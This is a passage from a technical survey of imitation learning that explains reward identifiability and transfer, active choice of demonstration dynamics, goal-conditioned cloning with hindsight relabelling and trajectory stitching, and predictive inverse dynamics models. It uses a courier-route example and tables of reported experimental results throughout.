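$$\text{hill}-1\times\text{km}=\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}\approx1.10,\qquad \text{hill}-3\times\text{km}=\ln\frac{0.40}{0.60}\approx-0.41.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives a cost of 0.75 per kilometre, and the hill must then cost 1.85.

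Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that the same idea can recover an entire reward function, up to a constant, from two experts who share a reward but face different dynamics or discount the future differently. Their condition on the two environments was hard to check, and Rolland and colleagues replaced it with an equivalent test. The formula above must give the same reward in both environments, so for every state and action

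$$v_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')]-v_2(s)+\gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')]=\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(a\mid s)}{\pi_1(a\mid s)}.$$

The demonstrations supply the right-hand side, and the unknowns are two numbers per state. Demonstrations cannot reveal a constant added to every reward, so the equations can at best determine everything else. They do so exactly when 2|*S*| − 1 of them are independent.

On a 100-cell grid, that means 199 independent equations out of 400. Two experts were enough in one of Rolland and colleagues' tests, although the experts' worlds differed only in how often a move went in a random direction (20% or 40% of the time). Two experts in the same world can also be enough if one is more patient than the other.

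No number of experts is enough to identify the reward fully when part of the state changes by itself. The courier may enjoy sunny mornings, but no choice of road affects the weather, so the courier's choices can't reveal this and the robot doesn't need to know it. Rolland and colleagues therefore also ask the less demanding question of whether every reward that fits the existing demonstrations leads to the right policy in the new environment. This is true exactly when demonstrations from the new environment would add no information about the reward. In a town with a 3 km flat road and a 2 km hilly one, for example, both pairs of penalties predict 75%, so the robot can work there without learning the penalty for a kilometre.

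In a grid with a shifting wind, the reward was never identifiable, but a learner given demonstrations under four wind patterns could still plan optimally under others. The reward was also unidentifiable in a model of a company's investment decisions, because productivity rose and fell whatever the company did. Two experts provided only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment made it fully identifiable. A simple reward can therefore help with transfer as well as reduce the number of demonstrations needed, provided the designers choose the right features.

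### How different the second town should be

These tests assume that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly, but real recordings give only estimates. Suppose the flat road in the second town were 2.1 km long instead of 4 km. The two equations would still determine the two unknowns, but subtracting one from the other would leave only a tenth of the cost of a kilometre. An error of 0.1 in the logarithm of the measured odds would then cause an error of 1 in that cost, compared with 0.05 for the 4 km road.

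Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper on transferability treats this as a matter of degree. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) summarises its condition for transfer, which is that the parts of the reward revealed by the old dynamics must overlap enough with those revealed by the new dynamics. In each environment, some changes to the reward leave behaviour unchanged, and we can measure the mismatch by the angle between one environment's changes and the other's. In the first town, behaviour stays the same if both penalties rise equally. In the second, it stays the same if the hill penalty rises by three for every one added to the penalty per kilometre. Plotted as directions on a graph, these changes are about 27° apart. The angle between the first town and the town with the 2.1 km road is less than 3°.

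A small angle makes transfer easy. The two pairs of penalties predict 73% and 75% there, so it hardly matters which one the robot has learned. But for the same reason, recordings from that town provide very little evidence about which pair is right. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, also guarantee transfer only between environments that are similar enough, and their guarantee is for experts who always act optimally.

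### Choosing which dynamics to request

In a robotics laboratory, changing the friction of a table or the mass of an object may be easy, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin and colleagues proposed a method for choosing the conditions for the next demonstration.

They measure how much a set of dynamics reveals by how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to small changes in the reward. Call this information *H*<sub>P</sub> for dynamics *P*, and let *H*<sub>k</sub> be the total collected after *k* rounds. The method requests the dynamics with the largest gain,

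$$g_k(P)=\max_{u}\ \frac{u^{\top}H_P\,u}{u^{\top}H_k\,u},$$

where *u* is a direction in which the reward could change. The gain is large when the expert's behaviour under *P* depends on something that earlier demonstrations have barely tested. By this measure, one morning in the town with the 4 km road says roughly 400 times as much about the courier's unresolved trade-off as one in the town with the 2.1 km road.

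The calculation depends on the reward that the learner is trying to find. Suppose a third town has a flat road of 40 km. If the penalty per kilometre is 1, the courier will never take the road, and the learner will find out only that the penalty isn't very small. If the penalty is 0.10, the courier will take it on about 6% of mornings, and the exact share will be very informative. The learner therefore starts by requesting each of the available dynamics in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward.

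Assuming the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss in dynamics *P* after *n* rounds of *m* demonstrations is at most

$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm}+g_\perp(P)\,B^2.$$

Here *d*<sub>U</sub> is the number of independent directions of the reward that the available dynamics reveal, *d*<sub>⋆</sub> is a similar quantity adjusted for noise, and *B* limits the size of the weights. The first term shrinks with more demonstrations and doesn't depend on the number of available dynamics. The second term accounts for directions that none of the available dynamics reveal, and it is zero for any of those dynamics. If a new town has a ferry and no recorded town did, the courier's dislike of ferries stays unknown however many mornings the company records in the other towns.

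Villin and colleagues tested this on random environments with 20 states and five actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from a set of ten dynamics, then measured its worst loss over 1,000 new dynamics. In the "even" sets, all the dynamics differed from one another to a similar degree, while in the "uneven" sets, some were near-duplicates and others were isolated.

| Method | Loss × 100, even set | Loss × 100, uneven set |
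|---|---:|---:|
| Reward, dynamics chosen actively, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, each of the dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloning, one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME: one robust policy, several dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |

When all the demonstrations came from one set of dynamics, the reward learner did worse than the cloner on both sets, despite having a considerable advantage. It could calculate a new policy for every test environment, while the cloner used the same policy everywhere.

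Varied demonstrations also helped when the agent did not make a new plan for each environment. RIME trains a single policy to imitate experts under several dynamics, and it removed most of the cloner's loss on the even sets. It did not help on the uneven sets, where actively choosing the dynamics made the most difference. The version without a warm-up did best on those sets, although the guarantee doesn't cover it.

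In a second experiment, the learner could choose among 100 small mazes with three possible goals. The active method without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often requested mazes where walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wandered at random in these, which showed that it valued all the ordinary cells equally. A human expert would probably give up or ask what was wrong with the maze, so the reduction in demonstrations depends heavily on an expert who follows the assumed choice rule even when the task is impossible.

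### A moved wall and a disabled ant

When the expert can't be recorded under several dynamics, the state-only version of AIRL is meant to learn a transferable reward from a single environment. Fu and colleagues proved that any reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This restriction suits a task such as reaching a place, but a state-only reward can't represent the preferences of an expert who cares about the actions themselves, such as a courier who dislikes braking hard.

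"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (AIRL) tests whether a reward learned in one environment can be used to train a new policy in another. In a small maze, a wall was moved from the right side to the left, so a robot that had learned to go round on the left now had to go round on the right. Only the version of AIRL whose reward depended on the state alone produced a policy that consistently reached the goal. When the reward also depended on the action, the new policy followed the old path into the wall.

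In a harder test, AIRL and GAIL first learned from a simulated four-legged ant running forwards, and were then tested on an ant whose front legs had been shrunk and disabled. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to turn the disabled ant to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs, and scored 130. The policy GAIL had learned on the intact ant scored −59 on the disabled one. Training on the true reward gave 316, so the inferred reward captured a useful part of the task, but far from all of it.

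In *OPIRL*, Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021) repeated these tests with slightly different bodies and a new method that needs less practice because it reuses old trials. They also transferred a policy learned by DAC, an extension of GAIL, without further training.

| Policy in the new conditions | Maze, wall moved | Ant, legs doubled in length | Ant, two front legs shortened |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
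| DAC's policy, transferred directly | −32.1 | −4.1 | −39.4 |
| Trained on AIRL's reward | −44.4 | −42.8 | −9.1 |
| Trained on OPIRL's reward | −14.4 | 2,024 | 622 |
| Trained on the true reward | −8.4 | 5,419 | 730 |

OPIRL's reward worked well in the maze and on the ant with shortened legs. On the ant with longer legs, its average was under 40% of the true reward's, and results varied a lot between runs. AIRL's reward failed in all three tests. This is weak evidence against state-only rewards, because AIRL had also performed poorly on the ordinary versions of such tasks when Hoshino and colleagues limited it to a million steps. The failure does show that a theorem about what a method learns by the end of training is little help if training never reaches that point.

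Both experiments compare a policy that practised in the new body with one that didn't, so they overstate the advantage of describing the task with a reward. But practice requires a way to score attempts, and no expert had demonstrated how to run with two disabled legs. An inferred reward can supply that score when the original demonstrations no longer show what to do.

### When the reward is flat away from the demonstrations

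A reward can also fail in new conditions because it gives too little guidance. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined this with a task in which a point had to move to the centre of a square. The four demonstrations followed paths that together formed an X. Maximum-entropy methods raise the reward where the expert went and lower it where the learner went. With a flexible network, this produced a high reward along the X and a uniformly low reward everywhere else, so a learner that starts between the arms of the X gets the same low reward in every direction.

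BC-IRL judges a reward by the policy that it produces:

1. Let the policy practise in the environment and take a step towards higher reward.
2. Measure the squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the expert's actions in the demonstrations.
3. Work out how a small change to the reward would have changed that update, and adjust the reward to make the difference smaller.

Step 2 uses the behavioural cloning loss to train the reward instead of the policy. Because the policy explores while it learns, the reward has to be useful in places the expert never visited. In the point task, the learned reward was a smooth bowl around the centre.

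The experimenters then trained new policies from starting positions outside the original range. After five million steps, the average squared distance from the goal was 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.53 with AIRL's, although AIRL's results varied widely. After 15 million steps, AIRL's average fell to 0.08. Its reward peaked near the goal, so the main problem had been that it gave the learner too little guidance on how to get there.

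They also trained a robot arm on 100 demonstrations of reaching for points in a cube with 20 cm sides, and tested it on larger cubes. In the table, "Reward" means that a new policy was trained on the inferred reward in the test conditions, and "Policy" means that the robot used its original policy without further training.

| What the robot transferred | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
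| BC-IRL, reward | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| AIRL, reward | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| BC-IRL, policy | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| Cloning, policy | 86% | 56% | 35% |

The demonstrated region makes up only about 5% of the largest cube's volume. Even AIRL's reward did far better than the cloned policy on the middle cube, but it had no advantage on the largest. BC-IRL led cloning there by 41 percentage points. Its lead was 13 points when neither robot could practise in the new conditions, and the other 28 came from training with the reward. The result for the largest cube also varied by about 16 points in either direction.

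Szot and colleagues changed the starting positions and goals but kept the dynamics the same, so their results don't show that BC-IRL's reward would still work with a closed road or a missing leg. Reaching for a point is also close to an ideal case for learning a reward, because distance to the target describes the task almost completely, while the right joint movements differ for every target.

A method from July 2026 divides the work between two learned scores. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, consider a robot that has a few demonstrations of a new task, many demonstrations of related tasks, and the chance to practise the new one. Their reward is

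$$d(s,a)+\lambda\,\big[p(s)-p(s')\big].$$

The first part, *d*, estimates whether an action looks like expert behaviour for the task in a given demonstration. It trains on all the tasks together, so it can learn what expert behaviour has in common across different objects and layouts. The second part uses *p*, an estimate of how many steps the robot is from the nearest state an expert would visit. The robot earns a bonus whenever it gets closer.

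That bonus has almost exactly the form of a shaping term. Shaping is therefore risky when a learner mistakes it for part of the task and carries it to new dynamics, but it can be very useful as guidance if the learner estimates it again in the environment where it is practising. Adding the bonus to GAIL improved its results on three of five tasks.

Across nine tasks, including a maze, block stacking and opening a door, the combined reward led to an average success rate of 81.2%. Liu and Zhang also took the best of nine alternatives on each task, and the combined reward's average was 24.7 percentage points higher than theirs. The best cloning method averaged 40.7%, ahead of GAIL at 35.9% and a multi-task version of AIRL at 26.1%. Unlike the cloning method, GAIL and AIRL could practise the task, but they apparently failed to infer a useful reward from so few demonstrations.

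With 200 demonstrations of the new task, the combined reward averaged 85% over five tasks, against 70% for a group of older methods that included cloning, but Liu and Zhang no longer see a clear advantage. That many demonstrations covered most of the variation in object positions and layouts. A cloner can handle new conditions of this kind if someone records enough of them in advance.

### Planning when several rewards still fit

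Sometimes the robot has to act in a new town when all the recordings come from another and nobody can collect more. Suppose the new town has a flat road of 5 km and a hilly road of 1 km. If the reward function subtracts 0.10 per kilometre and 1.20 for the hill, the flat road's reward is higher by 0.80. If it subtracts 1.00 per kilometre and 2.10 for the hill, the hilly road's reward is higher by 1.90.

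In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) sort existing approaches by how they handle this. Most algorithms return one reward that fits and plan with it, which works if that reward happens to be the right one. For the courier, whether the learner finds the right reward can depend on the arbitrary costs from which it started its search.

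A cautious robot would minimise its largest possible loss. It could lose up to 1.90 on the flat road and up to 0.80 on the hill, so it takes the hill. This is reasonable if one bad mistake would be much worse than a series of small ones. But the choice depends on the least favourable reward, however implausible, and the calculation is generally hard in large problems. The designers also have to limit how large the rewards can be, since otherwise the possible loss has no limit.

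The remaining option is to weight the candidate rewards and minimise the average loss. If the designers give the first pair of penalties a weight of 80%, the flat road has the lower average loss, so the robot takes it. Because a policy's expected total is a weighted sum of the rewards it collects, the robot can plan once with the average reward, here penalties of 0.28 per kilometre and 1.38 for the hill, and get the same answer without planning separately for each candidate.

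Everything then depends on the weights. A common choice is to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, which sounds neutral. Lazzati and Metelli proved that it isn't, because some policies are optimal for a larger share of those rewards than others, so the learner favours certain kinds of expert before seeing any demonstrations. They constructed weights that treat all policies equally and found a simple formula for the average reward, or centroid. For an expert who always acts optimally, it gives 1 point for the expert's action and 0 for any other action in each state the expert visited. For a softly optimal expert who visits every state, it is

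$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

up to a change of scale.

This is again the cloned policy rewritten as a reward. A robot that used the courier's scores to choose higher-scored roads more often, but not always, would take the flat road on 75% of mornings in any town, however long the road was. Lazzati and Metelli simulated an expert moving around a grid, then reversed the arrow controls so that "left" moved right. The robot planned its way to cells the expert had visited so that it could repeat the expert's actions there, even though those actions now led somewhere else.

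Averaging gave the courier's robot a more useful answer because the designers had already decided that only distance and climbing matter, and that every kilometre counts the same. If any turn could have any score, a neutral average over the courier's possible purposes would only lead the robot to repeat the courier's turns.

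## Goal-conditioned policies: telling the learner where the expert was heading

If a learner lacks only the expert's destination, its designers can supply that as a goal label, and the learner doesn't need to infer a whole reward function.

### Two destinations and one fork

Suppose the courier's company has forty recordings of vans passing the same fork. Twenty drivers steered 30° left, towards the harbour, and twenty steered 30° right, towards the market. The recordings don't include destinations and the vans all approach the fork the same way, so a cloner's training data pairs one state with two different actions.

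If the cloner outputs a single steering angle and minimises squared error, its best prediction is the average of the recorded angles:

$$\hat a=\arg\min_a\Big[\tfrac12(a+30)^2+\tfrac12(a-30)^2\Big]=0.$$

The learner's average squared error is 900 if it drives straight and 1,800 if it turns either way. It therefore steers between the two roads, which none of the forty drivers did. Another thousand recordings in the same proportions would leave the average steering angle at zero.

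A cloner that outputs probabilities gives each turn 50% and picks one at random, as a well-trained diffusion policy would. This keeps it on the road but doesn't get it to the right place. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, describe what happens when a cloner learns from a pool of experts whose purposes, *h*, are missing from the data. It learns

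$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_h P(h\mid s)\,\pi_h(a\mid s),$$

the average of the experts' policies, weighted by how likely each purpose is in that state. By a classic result that they cite, this pooled policy visits every state as often as the experts did collectively. Half the robot's trips end at the harbour, just as half the recorded trips did. But a dispatcher who wants a parcel delivered to the harbour will be disappointed half the time, and on a route with three such forks, seven times in eight.

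A goal label solves the problem for both cloners. All the examples labelled "harbour" turn left and all those labelled "market" turn right, so even the squared-error cloner learns the correct angle for each. The label greatly improves sample efficiency in this example, because one labelled recording per destination could be enough, whereas no number of unlabelled recordings would be.

### Hindsight relabelling

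A recording can also show how to reach places that were not the expert's destination. On the way to the customer, the courier passes the church, so the first part of the recording is a demonstration of how to reach the church. Hindsight relabelling uses this to create more training examples:

1. Pick a recording and a step *t* in it at random.
2. Pick a later step in the same recording, and treat the state there as the goal.
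3. Train the policy to predict the action at step *t* from the state at step *t* and that goal.
4. Repeat with other steps and other recordings.

A recording of *T* steps gives *T*(*T* − 1)/2 such examples, or 1,225 for a recording of 50 steps. These examples reuse the same few dozen actions. The policy learns from the additional labels which places an action leads towards, but not what the expert would do in places the recording doesn't cover.

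Ding, Phielipp and colleagues (2019), in *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*, point out that relabelling expert recordings assumes the expert took the quickest way from each state in the recording to every later one. A similar assumption holds if the courier minimises a sum of penalties for distance and climbing, because any part of the best route is also the best route between its own endpoints. The relabelled trip to the church will then reflect the courier's dislike of hills. The assumption fails when a recording covers several errands. If the courier drops a parcel at the school and then goes to the farm, relabelling teaches the robot to go to the farm by way of the school.

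Relabelling also gives credit for luck. If each recording's label is its final stop, Bayes' rule gives the policy that the cloner learns:

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}.$$

The cloner weights each action by how often the drivers took it and how often it then led to the goal, so it doesn't always choose the best one. Suppose half the drivers take a road from which 90% of trips end at the harbour, and half take a road from which 60% do. With the harbour as its goal, the cloned policy takes the better road only 60% of the time. If the rest of the trip depends only on chance, it arrives on 78% of trips instead of the possible 90%. This hardly matters when all the drivers choose well.

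### What relabelling added to cloning

Ding and colleagues tested relabelling with 20 demonstrations on each of four simulated tasks: moving a point through four connected rooms, pushing a block, picking up and placing a block, and stacking two blocks. They measured the share of all feasible goals that the policy could reach. The cloners with and without relabelling both received the expert's original goal, so the comparison isolates the benefit of the additional labels. Relabelling improved cloning on all four tasks. In the four rooms, the cloner without relabelling could not reach many places the demonstrations had passed through.

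Ding and colleagues also gave GAIL's discriminator the goal as an input and let the robot practise, rewarding it for reaching the goal as well as for resembling the expert. This method, goalGAIL, learned faster than practice with hindsight relabelling alone and eventually reached more goals than ordinary GAIL. It was especially useful when the demonstrations were poor. In one experiment, the simulated expert chose a random action between 10% and 50% of the time, depending on the task, and its other actions were often noisy too. Adding a cloning loss to the robot's practice then barely helped, but goalGAIL still benefited from the demonstrations. They suggest this is because a discriminator can reward any movement in the right direction, whereas cloning trains the robot to copy the expert's exact actions, including its mistakes.

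Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, used relabelling to learn without an expert. In their method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, the robot begins with random actions. It tries to reach a goal, relabels the attempt with the states it actually reached, clones its own actions under those labels, and tries again with the improved policy. On five simulated tasks, including Lunar Lander and pushing an object with a robot arm, the method generally matched or beat two standard reinforcement learning methods, though it was slightly worse than one of them at opening a door.

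Ghosh and colleagues did not compare their method with cloning that ignores the goal, so their results don't measure the value of the goal label. The closest they came to testing fixed recordings was a version that collected all its data with one unchanging policy, and it learned much more slowly. When they added demonstrations of the pushing task, each with a different goal, the robot improved faster than it had from scratch. A value-based method given the same demonstrations barely improved on the policy it had cloned from them.

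Their theory helps explain why practice matters. In an environment where outcomes are certain, a policy loses less than ε*T* if its action probabilities are within ε of the ideal relabelled policy's for every state and goal. But this bound assumes that the policy collecting the data has some chance of taking every action in every state. Expert demonstrations fall far short of that, because a good courier never tries most of the wrong turns.

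Relabelling discards some of the information in the robot's own failures. If the robot sets out for the harbour and ends up at the market, relabelling turns the attempt into a successful example of reaching the market. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) criticises the method for ignoring that these turns were wrong for the harbour. This is a smaller problem with expert recordings, because most of those trips reach their intended goals.

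### Joining two recordings

Suppose one set of recordings shows trips from the depot past the church to the customer, and another shows trips from the school past the church to the farm. A dispatcher asks the robot to go from the depot to the farm. A person who had seen both sets would drive to the church as in the first set, then on to the farm as in the second. Reinforcement learning researchers call this stitching.

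Relabelling doesn't produce an example of this trip, because no single recording contains the depot followed by the farm. In the formula above, *P*(*g* | *s*, *a*) and *P*(*g* | *s*) are both zero, so the right-hand side is zero divided by zero. The training data therefore don't directly constrain the policy's output, which depends on how the network extrapolates. Ghugare and colleagues proved, using an example with only five states, that unlimited data from the same experts may never contain such a pair. They call the missing ability combinatorial generalisation, because the start and the goal appear separately in the training data but never together.

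Earlier papers reported that goal-conditioned cloning did well on mazes intended to test stitching. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start-goal pairs used for testing in those mazes appeared together in the training data. They built new datasets in which each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region of a maze, with only a small overlap between regions. A rolling ball or a four-legged ant had to travel from one region to another in mazes of three sizes, with two to six new start-goal pairs per maze.

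They tested two supervised policies. RvS is an ordinary neural network that takes the state and the goal as input, and Decision Transformer also takes a short history of states and actions. Both did poorly on the new pairs. Giving Decision Transformer ten times as much data, 10 million steps in total, barely helped in the ball mazes, and adding layers to the network had no effect.

Occasional successes can also be misleading. In a world with five places and two actions, the network learned to make the unseen trip in three of ten training runs. In those three, it had learned to go up from the start whatever the goal, which happened to be correct. In the other seven, it had learned to go right whenever it was given that goal, wherever it was. Ghugare and colleagues then changed the data so that the correct action at the start depended on the goal, and all ten runs failed. In a slightly larger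 world, the same change cut the successful runs from ten to zero.

Their remedy is another kind of relabelling. The program first groups all the recorded states by distance so that it can find nearby ones. Given the example "at the depot, bear left to reach the church", it looks for a state near the church in any recording, finds one on the way to the farm, and sometimes replaces the church with the farm as the goal. The policy then has an example of how to leave the depot for the farm.

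This improved RvS on five of the six maze tasks. It also helped on all four tasks with camera images, and raised performance by up to a factor of 2.5 across the experiments. However, the method assumes that nearby states lead to similar places. Two points on opposite banks of a river may be 20 metres apart on the map but an hour apart by road, and a label that puts the goal across the river would teach the robot a trip it can't make. A reward learner with a correct road map avoids this problem because its planner joins only roads that meet.

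Another approach is to learn distances between states as well as actions. If the church is 10 steps from the depot and the farm is 12 steps from the church, the farm is at most 22 steps from the depot. The learner can work this out without a recording of the whole trip. Temporal-difference learning does something similar by updating each state's estimated value from the estimate for the next state. Information can then pass between recordings that share a state. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) keeps the supervised policy but adds the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal to its inputs.

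Temporal-difference learning may not be essential for this, and it doesn't always work. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Monte Carlo methods, which learn values only from what eventually happened in each attempt. Simulated agents had to carry boxes to target positions on a grid. After practising with two boxes while a third was already in place, agents trained with most methods of both kinds could move all three. Larger networks narrowed the gap between performance in practice and in the test.

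In a harder test, the agent had to move boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter of the grid after practising only moves between adjacent quarters. The temporal-difference method succeeded almost every time with one box but never with four, partly because it reached arrangements it had not met in practice. These agents collected 500 million steps of experience and learned values, so their success doesn't contradict the finding that supervised policies trained on fixed recordings rarely join those recordings together. It does make it less certain that larger networks can never help.

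### Results on OGBench

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a larger benchmark for learning to reach goals from fixed data. In its mazes, the "navigate" recordings follow a noisy expert from one random goal to another, while each "stitch" recording covers at most four cells. In tests on the giant maze, the start and goal can be up to 30 cells apart, according to *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025).

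The table compares goal-conditioned cloning with HIQL, a method that learns values for each goal and uses them to pick intermediate targets. The figures are success rates averaged over five test goals and eight training runs.

| Task | Cloning, navigate | HIQL, navigate | Cloning, stitch | HIQL, stitch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant, medium maze | 29% | 96% | 45% | 94% |
| Ant, large maze | 24% | 91% | 3% | 67% |
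| Ant, giant maze | 0% | 65% | 0% | 2% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 8% | 89% | 29% | 88% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 1% | 49% | 6% | 28% |

The ant's results in the large maze are what we would expect if cloning can't join recordings. Cloning's success rate fell from 24% to 3% when the recordings became short, while HIQL still succeeded two times in three. But cloning did better with short recordings in the medium maze and in both humanoid mazes, so joining recordings can't be its only difficulty. Long recordings probably gave worse results there because they wander between unrelated goals, so relabelling an early step with a much later goal teaches the policy a detour. A short recording goes more or less directly to its end. Cloning must also have generalised to some new pairs to reach 45%. In another task, some recordings showed an ant walking without a ball and others showed it dribbling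 one. Cloning reached 24% in the open arena, the highest of six methods, while HIQL reached 15%.

OGBench is a hard test for cloning because its recordings don't demonstrate the tasks it tests. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) describes the maze data as free exploration and the manipulation data as unstructured play, so a plain cloned policy reproduces typical behaviour instead of solving any one task. Cloning should do much better than these scores for a company that has good recordings of the exact task it wants done.

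Value-based methods have continued to improve. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, raised the best average score on five of OGBench's hardest long tasks from 55 to 64. Their method repeatedly cuts a recorded route in half, learns the values of the short pieces first, and multiplies them to get the value of the whole:

$$V(s,g)=V(s,w)\,V(w,g),\qquad V=\gamma^{\text{number of steps}}.$$

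Here *w* is the midpoint, and multiplying the values is equivalent to adding the distances. A route of 1,000 steps needs only about ten levels of halving, so errors have fewer chances to build up. This procedure covers only recorded routes, so a second training objective connects pieces of different recordings to search for shorter routes. Removing either objective made the results worse.

### Goals stated in words

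A goal can also be an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf". Many recent robots use vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. An instruction is more convenient for the user than a target state, but it makes hindsight relabelling harder because a person or another model has to write a sentence describing what the robot achieved, whereas a later camera image is already in the recording.

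The policy also has to connect the words to the scene, which *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), calls semantic grounding. The robot has to find the right cup among similar ones and notice details such as its handle. Recognising a new cup isn't enough to work out how to grip it, and a movement that suits one arm may be impossible for another. The survey lists generalisation to new tasks, surroundings and bodies among the field's open challenges. It also describes systems in which a language model chooses among skills the robot already has. This could help the robot perform familiar actions in a new order, provided it can carry out each one from wherever the last one ends.

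Some current robot models tie their movements to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction, a failure described earlier as a form of causal confusion. The networks in the five-place world that ignored their goal failed in much the same way. If every kitchen scene in the training data comes with the instruction to wash a cup, a policy can predict the actions from the kitchen alone. Recording demonstrations of several instructions in the same kitchen would remove that shortcut.

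### When nobody supplies the goal

Goal-conditioned policies don't choose their own goals. In training, relabelling can take the goal from the recording, but where the path forks, the dispatcher has to tell the robot where to go. The dispatcher also has to decide how much of the final state matters. For example, a photograph of a finished dinner table doesn't show whether the fork must be to the left of the plate or just near it. In OGBench's standard tests, a goal is a complete state, including the positions of the ant's joints, although success in the mazes depends on its location. Park and colleagues also offer a version that supplies only the relevant details, which the designers had to identify.

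*Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem with a single demonstration in which an expert arranges a circle, a triangle and a square. The expert may have wanted the triangle to be between the other two shapes, to be close to both, or to be close only to the square. All these goals fit the demonstration, but they lead to different arrangements when the shapes start somewhere else. Relabelling the demonstration with its final state would not help to choose between the goals.

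Their method, GEM, represents the goal as a reward that depends on relationships between pairs of objects. It first uses a version of AIRL to fit a reward that includes every pair, and then simplifies it by asking questions:

1. Propose a change, such as ignoring the distance between the circle and the square, or treating the direction from the circle to the triangle as irrelevant.
2. Generate an arrangement that would be acceptable under the new goal but not under the current one.
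3. Ask a person, or a program standing in for one, whether that arrangement is acceptable.
4. Use the answer to keep or reject the change, and retrain the reward.

If direction doesn't matter, the learner can also rotate a pair of shapes it has already seen and give the rotated pair the same score, which provides new training data without another question. In experiments with simulated and human respondents, GEM generalised better than earlier methods and needed fewer questions. It still needs someone to answer those questions, as well as the single demonstration.

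Netanyahu and colleagues assumed that the robot had a model of the world and a planner able to reach any physically plausible arrangement. Their experiments therefore test whether a learner can identify the right goal when it already has the means to achieve it. Goal-conditioned cloning instead starts with a known goal and learns the movements needed to reach it. A robot with only one demonstration and no planner would need help both identifying the goal and learning the movements.

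## Predicting the expert's next state before choosing an action

A goal-conditioned policy needs a person or a planner to supply the goal. With predictive inverse dynamics, the robot produces its own targets, usually only a moment ahead. One model predicts a state that the expert would soon reach, and a second, the inverse dynamics model, predicts which action leads there from the current state. *Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models are Scalable Learners for Robotic Manipulation* named the approach and trained the two models together for robot arms.

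Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models*, an article for general readers, presents predicting the expert's next state as a way to make the expert's intent explicit. If that is right, the method does so without needing a reward function, goal labels or practice.

### Two models in place of one

Both models are already implicit in the expert's policy, which we can write as

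$$\pi(a\mid s)=\int p(s'\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid s,s')\,ds'.$$

Here *s*′ is the state *k* steps later. Unlike a dynamics model, the state predictor *p*(*s*′ | *s*) doesn't take an action as input. It predicts what will happen with the expert in control, so its predictions depend on both the expert's habits and how the world works. At the courier's fork, it predicts that the van will soon be on the left-hand road, and the inverse dynamics model π(*a* | *s*, *s*′) outputs the action that leads there, which is steering left.

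Designers can train the two models on different recordings. A video of the courier's van can train the predictor even if nobody logged the steering. If the predicted state is one step ahead, any driver's log can train the inverse dynamics model, because the steering that moves a van slightly to the left doesn't depend on who is driving or why. If the state is further ahead, there may be several ways to reach it, and a bad driver might choose a different one from the courier.

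Inverse dynamics was useful for imitation before anyone combined it with a predictor. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018), the learner first acts in the environment to learn which actions cause which changes in state. It then uses this knowledge to infer the missing actions in recordings of an expert's states, and trains a policy to choose the inferred action in each state.

### The variance that a known future removes

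Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?*, tried to explain why splitting the policy in two often reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Their first theorem compares the best possible cloner with the best possible inverse dynamics model, where each outputs a single action and pays the squared error. If the inverse dynamics model receives the true future state, its average error is lower than the cloner's by

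$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{s'\mid s}\big(\mathbb{E}[a\mid s,s']\big)\Big]\;\ge\;0.$$

The innermost term is the expert's average action when *s*′ followed *s*. The variance measures how much that average changes across possible futures, and the outer average runs over the states the expert visits. The proof applies the law of total variance, which splits the variance of the expert's actions in a state into a part that the future explains and a part it doesn't. The cloner's error includes both parts, while the inverse dynamics model's error includes only the second.

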